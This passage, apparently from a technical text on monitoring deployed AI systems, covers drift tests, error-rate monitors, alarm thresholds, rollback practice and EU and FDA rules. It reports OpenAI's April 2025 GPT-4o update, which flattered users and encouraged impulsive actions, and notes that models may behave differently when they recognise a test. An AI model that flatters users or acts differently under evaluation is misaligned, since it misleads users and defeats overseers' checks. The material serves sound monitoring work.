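Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on classifiers trained on clean images and then given altered ones. For the MNIST digits, they set ε at ten percentage points and blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or shifted them sideways or up and down. Only shifting was consistently harmful, although people can easily read shifted digits. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they added fog at three levels of severity. The classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest fog consistently made these sets miss the right label too often.

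The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the system is within its bound, because the monitor raises one only when the data show a breach. To show compliance, engineers also need an upper limit on the current error rate. If the upper limit is below 2%, the assistant is within its bound, and if the lower limit is above 2%, it isn't. If 2% lies between the limits, the engineers can't yet tell.

The average error rate since deployment can also respond slowly to a change. Suppose the assistant gets 0.5% of its first 10,000 decisions wrong and then 4% of all later ones. Even without noise, the average takes another 7,500 decisions to reach 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step to catch later changes sooner. This controls the average run length rather than the false-alarm probability.

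Small violations take longer to detect than large ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method is longer when the error rate has risen less. Some betting-based tests can also ignore changes within a set tolerance, but the one in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) guarantees this only for a shift in the mean of normally distributed data with constant variance.

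### Detecting harmful shifts without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use a second model to predict the size of the main model's error on each case when the correct answers are missing. They choose a threshold using labelled cases from before deployment, then flag every later case whose predicted error exceeds it. The second model only has to rank most bad cases above most good ones, even if its predictions are inaccurate.

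Suppose the second model flags 20 of 1,000 reference tickets, and 16 of those decisions are wrong. False flags are then 0.4% of tickets. If it later flags 5% of tickets, and false flags are no more common than before, at least 4.6% of decisions are wrong:

error rate ≥ share flagged now − share falsely flagged before

The guarantee against false alarms depends on false flags not becoming more common. A new product line could break this assumption. If its unfamiliar tickets raise false flags to 3.5%, only 1.5% of tickets are flagged errors, and the calculated minimum of 4.6% may be far too high. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic settings, though they don't claim that it always holds exactly.

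They compared their method with a simpler one that averages the predicted errors. Across four datasets and more than 7,000 artificial shifts, their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is not fully direct, because each method was scored on its own set of harmful shifts. A shift counted as harmful for a method only if that method would have raised an alarm with the true errors, which made 2,971 shifts harmful for their method and 1,218 for the simpler one.

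They judged both methods by the same standard in a test on US census data. For each state, they trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then ran it on data from other states and years. The new method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 1% of harmful shifts. An operator relying on the new method could trust most of its alarms but would miss about half of the harmful shifts.

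*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for models that keep changing their own weights in response to unlabelled inputs. Such models can adjust to a noisy camera, for example, but they can also deteriorate until they give every image the same label. The monitor measures the model's uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer, and flags cases where this is high.

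Adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so a fixed threshold would flag too few cases. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each new version on the same 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment and reset the threshold. Their guarantee needs a weaker assumption than Amoukou and colleagues':

false flags now ≤ false flags before + missed errors now

The calculated minimum error rate remains correct despite extra false flags if the monitor misses at least as many real errors. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of tickets, including 1.4 percentage points of false flags, and misses errors on another 1.5%. The true error rate is 5.1%, which is above the calculated minimum of 4.6%.

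Schirmer and colleagues capped the chance of a false alarm at 20% and tolerated a rise in error of up to five points. On photographs with severe noise, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It stayed silent on unaltered photographs and on satellite images where error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a model they had deliberately made collapse by setting its learning rate too high.

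The monitor failed under severe shifts when models adapted only their last layer, because uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones well enough. A score based on an image's distance from the typical member of its class worked better. Engineers would therefore have to choose a score that suits the model in advance. Checking whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones on live data also requires knowing the correct answers, which Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

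Both guarantees limit false alarms, not missed violations. They would still hold after the ban on refunds for returns, when both monitors, like average thresholded confidence (ATC), would raise no alarm as the error rate rose to 20%.

A few correct answers can fix much of this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model judge the unlabelled cases and use a small audited sample to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

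judge's error rate on unaudited cases + true error rate on audited cases − judge's error rate on audited cases

Suppose a judge model marks 3% of 10,000 unaudited refund decisions as wrong. On 500 audited decisions, it marks 2.6% as wrong, while the auditors mark 1.4% as wrong. The estimated error rate is 3% + 1.4% − 2.6%, or 1.8%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it noisier. Unlike the label-free methods, it needs no assumptions about false flags.

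The gain over using the audited cases alone was modest. In a test with a small language model, each step brought one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones, and the questions became harder at step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas at about step 530. Alarms came earlier with a stronger judge, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest judge. In an image test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, the two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, and the monitor of Schirmer and colleagues never raised one. All these tests allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, so a team that wanted 1% would probably have to wait longer.

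### Rules that software can check

Some bounds are explicit enough that software can check every decision against them. Before the assistant pays a refund, a program can confirm that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid, that the customer asked within 14 days and that the item isn't a gift card. If a check fails, the program blocks the payment and passes the ticket to staff. These checks need no random sample or reference period, and they work from the first ticket after an update.

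The check depends on a correct rule and accurate data. If the company shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the program, the check will approve refunds that the company no longer allows. A wrong order date may cause the same error. Some rules also need a record of earlier actions. For example, an assistant could pay the same refund twice, with each payment below the limit, unless the program adds up all payments on an order. Checks on payments also don't detect when a customer deserved a refund and didn't get one.

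Many limits on a language model's behaviour can't be written as rules of this kind. A company may forbid its assistant to flatter customers or pressure them into dropping valid claims, but no list of banned words covers either. Engineers can ask another language model to judge the replies, though its verdicts are estimates. Suppose 0.5% of replies break the rule, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of acceptable replies. The judge then flags 2.4% of all replies, nearly five times the true rate, and only 18% of its flags are correct. Updating the judge can also change the measured rate when the assistant hasn't changed, so engineers need to audit the judge too.

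### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A system can break a stated limit that no test covers, even when every other result looks good. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

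OpenAI's rules for the model, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had checked before release.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally looked good |
| A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
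| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A deployment evaluation for sycophancy | None existed |

The company also ran safety evaluations, but those that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It chose to follow the positive test results over the experts' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

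The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting this problem because people often like agreeable answers, so a model that flatters its users can score better on approval while moving further outside its limits. The same preference may have helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial individually, so testing them one at a time wouldn't necessarily have revealed their combined effect.

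OpenAI concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests and other metrics look good.

A churn test would probably have shown that the update changed many replies, but most deliberate improvements to a model's personality would also change many replies. To find the violation, OpenAI needed both prompts that invited flattery or bad advice and a standard for judging the replies.

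A language model may also act differently when it recognises a test. If it passes 500 artificial prompts without a violation, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on its violation rate, but only for such prompts. Adding more of them would lower the limit without making it more relevant to real use. Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing real tickets at random after the assistant has decided them, so that the selection can't influence its decisions. For rare or dangerous situations, they may have too few real cases and have to rely on artificial ones, which should look as much like ordinary use as possible.

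## Thresholds, responses and regulation

Full audits are expensive, so companies usually rely on cheaper signals to decide when to look more closely. Someone has to choose the level at which a signal sets off an alarm, and the best level depends on how much harm false alarms, missed changes and delays would cause.

### Setting an alarm level from costs

Suppose engineers count how many refund decisions customers appeal each day and convert the count to a z-score, as on a control chart. Past incidents suggest that a harmful change raises the z-score by 2 and that about four such changes happen a year. An audit 20 days after each change finds anything the alarm has missed. A false alarm costs £500 in staff time, each day of an undetected change costs £300 in wrong decisions, and a missed change costs a further £5,000 because staff have to reopen old tickets. Then

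yearly cost = 500·F + 4·(300·T + 5,000·M)

F is the number of false alarms a year, T the average number of days a change lasts before the alarm or the audit, and M the chance that no alarm sounds in the 20 days. If daily readings are independent and normally distributed, and the alarm sounds above level c, then

F = 365 · P(Z > c)

q = P(Z > c − 2)

M = (1 − q)²⁰

T = (1 − M) / q

where Z is a standard normal variable and q is the daily chance of detecting the change.

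| Alarm level c | False alarms a year | Average days until alarm or audit | Chance of a miss | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8.3 | 2.0 | under 0.1% | £4,150 | £2,400 | £0 | £6,550 |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.1% | £1,130 | £3,890 | £10 | £5,030 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 3% | £250 | £7,320 | £630 | £8,200 |
| 3.5 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 25% | £40 | £13,460 | £5,020 | £18,520 |

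A level of 2.5 is the cheapest of the four. Without any alarm, the company would pay £44,000 a year. The costs are guesses, but 2.5 stays the cheapest if a false alarm costs anything from £250 to £1,000. If a false alarm cost £5,000, perhaps because staff had to stop all refunds while they investigated, a level of 3.0 would be cheapest. If each day of delay cost £3,000, a level of 2.0 would be.

The usual three-sigma limit would cost this company about £3,200 a year more than a 2.5-sigma limit. People who adopt an existing cut-off, such as the PSI thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25, also accept a trade-off between false alarms and delayed detection. They haven't chosen that trade-off, though it may happen to suit them.

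The formula omits some costs. It assigns the same cost to every false alarm, but staff who get too many may start to ignore real ones. Leest and colleagues list this alert fatigue among the main problems practitioners report, and attribute it partly to thresholds set without knowing what is normal in the business. The company's accounts may also omit the loss to a customer whose valid claim the assistant refuses. And if a harmful change doesn't affect appeals, no alarm level will detect it.

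### What to do after an alarm

Many organizations don't seem to have decided how to respond when monitoring detects an anomaly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), quotes a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A sensible plan starts with the easiest checks and with checks for faults that would make later checks misleading.

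Engineers should check the data pipeline first. Leest and colleagues describe a team whose model predicts which customers will leave a service. The team sets a rule that weekly activity can't exceed 168 hours, the number of hours in a week, so a higher value points to a data fault. It records which source tables feed each input, so that engineers can trace a broken input to its source. It also displays the date of the last training run, because a failed retraining job can otherwise go unnoticed.

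Next, engineers rerun the probe set. If the ticket assistant's answers differ from last week's by more than normal run-to-run variation, something in the system has changed, and engineers can compare saved copies of the weights, memory and prompt. If they don't, engineers should look for a change in the tickets or in company policy.

Staff then review a random sample of recent decisions, because neither check measures harm. They can also review the tickets that look most unusual but need to keep the two samples separate, because only the random one gives a fair estimate of the error rate. Complaints are not a substitute for the random sample. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback or answer them only when unhappy.

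Finally, engineers compare the estimated error rate and its margin of error with the 2% bound, and choose a response.

| Finding | Usual response |
|---|---|
| The pipeline damaged the data | Repair it and review the decisions made in the meantime |
| Errors within the bound, change probably temporary | Wait and keep the reference |
| Errors within the bound, change probably lasting | Accept the change and consider a new reference |
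| Errors above the bound because of an update | Roll back |
| Errors above the bound because customers or policy changed | Restrict the assistant, then retrain it |
| Too few audited cases to tell | Audit more, and restrict the assistant meanwhile if the possible harm is serious |

Engineers could restrict the assistant by sending all returns to staff or capping the refunds it can approve. When the possible harm is severe, they should do this as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards. A false alarm then causes more disruption, which is a reason to choose a restriction that is easy to lift.

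A rollback works only if engineers restore everything that contributed to the fault. If they restore last week's weights but leave this week's bad cases in memory, the assistant can keep making the same mistakes. Rolling back also doesn't help when the refund policy has changed, because the old version follows the old policy. Retraining needs correct labels, or the assistant will learn the error more thoroughly. The *DriftGuard* study found that even then, retraining may recover only part of the lost accuracy.

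### Resetting the reference

Engineers who accept a lasting change may want to compare future readings with the new pattern. They should first identify the cause, wait until the pattern has lasted for a period they chose in advance, and confirm by audit that errors are within the bound. The new reference should contain only data from after the change. Engineers should keep the old reference and record why they replaced it.

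An automatic reset skips these checks. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the audited error rate is more than one percentage point above its reference, then takes the current rate as the new reference. Ignoring noise, a rise in the assistant's error rate from 0.5% to 1.7% triggers an alarm and a reset, and so does a later rise to 2.9%. If nobody acts on the two alarms, the monitor raises no further alarm while the error rate stays at 2.9%, although that is well above the bound. If the monitor also detects falls, the next alarm may come when engineers fix the fault.

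ADWIN is designed to discard old data after it detects a change, which moves its reference. This is useful for a learner that needs recent examples, but a company that uses ADWIN to protect customers should pair it with a fixed limit so that the 2% bound doesn't move with the reference.

### When the metric becomes a target

Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge. According to this law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. A drift score is easy to lower without making the system safer. Suppose managers reward a team for keeping the PSI of the ticket mix low. The earlier shift of ten percentage points from deliveries to returns gave a PSI of 0.063. If the team merges deliveries and returns into one category, that category's share is 70% in both periods and the PSI drops to zero.

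A churn target can be worse because it can discourage improvements. A team with a strict 5% limit would have rejected the earlier update, which had 6% churn but raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Engineers could also meet the limit by filling the probe set with easy tickets, whose answers rarely change.

The workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. For the ticket assistant, that would mean monitoring the ticket mix, which takes almost no effort to measure, and neglecting audited errors.

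Automatic retraining changes the quantity that the monitor measures. If each retraining also makes the latest tickets the new reference, input drift falls to nearly zero whether or not the assistant's decisions have improved. Retraining can also set off the next alarm. If fine-tuning typically changes 6% of the assistant's answers, and churn above 5% triggers more fine-tuning, the system will keep retraining.

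Acting on alarms also makes it harder to judge their accuracy. Suppose nobody acts on the assistant's alarms in the first year, and errors exceed the bound after eight out of ten. In the second year, engineers retrain after every alarm, and errors exceed the bound after only two out of ten. A reader of the records could conclude that the alarms had become much less accurate, when retraining had prevented the harm. To check whether retraining made the difference, engineers can run the old version on copies of the new tickets and compare its error rate with the new version's.

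### Limiting change in advance

Engineers can also cap how much the system may change before anyone reviews it. They could limit how many cases the ticket assistant replaces each week, require approval for any update whose churn exceeds a set level, or penalize fine-tuning that moves output probabilities far from the base model's.

The main argument for a cap on turnover is that it limits the damage a fault can do before anyone notices. Suppose a fault starts writing bad cases to the assistant's memory, and auditors find it three weeks later. If the assistant replaces a random 20% of its cases each week, up to 49% of its memory may be bad by then. With a cap of 2% a week, at most 6% would be. Slower turnover also gives auditors time to collect enough decisions from roughly the same version.

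A cap on turnover slows adaptation. Suppose the assistant's 1,000 cases include 200 returns, all of which ended in a refund. Returns make up 20% of tickets, and the assistant copies the decision from a randomly chosen past return. If the company then bans refunds on returns, the error rate rises to 20%. If staff can replace only 20 outdated cases a week, they need nine weeks to bring the error rate down to the 2% bound. Without the cap, they could replace all 200 in one week.

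A fixed cap therefore suits automatic changes better than deliberate ones. The company could keep the limit of 20 cases a week for anything the assistant learns by itself. An engineer could then delete all the outdated cases on the day the policy changes, after testing the result on the probe set. Even then, a cap doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a single frequently retrieved case can change many decisions.

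### What reviews of monitoring practice found

The NIST report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, from checking whether a system still works as intended to tracking its effects on society.

Participants asked how to establish a performance baseline for judging whether a system still works, and how to set a "deviation threshold" that would trigger a review or correction. Rao and colleagues list both as gaps and don't recommend values for either. They also list the lack of reliable correct answers as a barrier. On drift, participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how monitoring changes when alarms lead quickly to interventions. Some effects appear only over long periods, so detecting them requires more logging and a longer wait.

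The report also found that people seemed to know roughly what they wanted to measure in technical monitoring but not how to measure it, while in legal monitoring they were less sure what to measure. These findings come from notes of invited participants' views, so they indicate which problems practitioners consider difficult but not how common each problem is.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources. It is separate from the 2026 review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues. About 53% of the sources tested their ideas in laboratory experiments, simulations or similar exercises, 24% proposed a solution without evaluating it, and only 13% evaluated their ideas in industry. Nearly 70% of the industry sources reported no limitations, compared with 32% of the academic ones.

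According to the review, teams often decide what to monitor based on past incidents, intuition or trial and error. Several sources list having to set thresholds by hand as a drawback of their own methods. The review calls for systematic ways to choose thresholds that balance sensitivity against alert fatigue. The cost calculation above is a simple example, though it needs estimates that many teams don't have. Only one of the 136 sources measured business value, and it was also the only one to track how often a company rolls back a model or how long it takes to recover. Without such records, a company can't easily estimate the cost of a day's delay. The review doesn't cover language models, for which monitoring practice may be even less settled.

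### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its technical duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Shop refunds aren't in Annex III, so the duties probably don't apply to the ticket assistant, but they would normally apply to a similar assistant that screened job applications.

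Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 15 sets requirements for performance but doesn't name any drift metric, so a provider could comply through repeated audits without measuring distance, though stored cases would help the provider find feedback loops.

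Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring both drift measurement and proof of performance. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Because a system that learns every week could then need a new assessment every week, the article exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

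To rely on that exemption, a provider needs evidence that each change stayed within the description. For example, the documentation for a hiring assistant might allow weekly fine-tuning with churn of at most 5% and an error rate of at most 2%. An update with 6% churn would fall outside the plan even if errors fell. Under the Act, it would count as a substantial modification only if it also affected compliance or changed the system's intended purpose. The Act leaves the choice of metric and limit to the provider and whoever assesses the system.

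Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Drift readings can help a provider decide when to investigate, but a low reading can't show compliance, as the shop's refund ban illustrates.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Lawmakers gave several reasons, including that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give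 equivalent protection.

The start date for monitoring under Article 72 is unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in some Annex I products, which is hard to reconcile with a delay to the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. Article 113 sets the dates, so providers of such products should check it before assuming that they have until 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

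### Change control plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices, including software. A manufacturer ordinarily needs new permission from the agency before significantly changing a device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

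In guidance finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for modifying an AI-enabled device describe the modifications, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, but it sets out what the agency expects in a submission.

Suppose the maker of a chest X-ray model plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a fixed test set, and to do no worse than the current version on images from the old scanners. If the new version finds only 88%, the maker can't release it under the plan. The plan requires proof of performance before each change but no general measure of drift, although the maker could use a drift reading to decide when to retrain.

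A plan of this kind governs only changes the manufacturer makes, so it wouldn't have prevented the decline in Kopanitsa's hospital systems, whose models nobody had changed.
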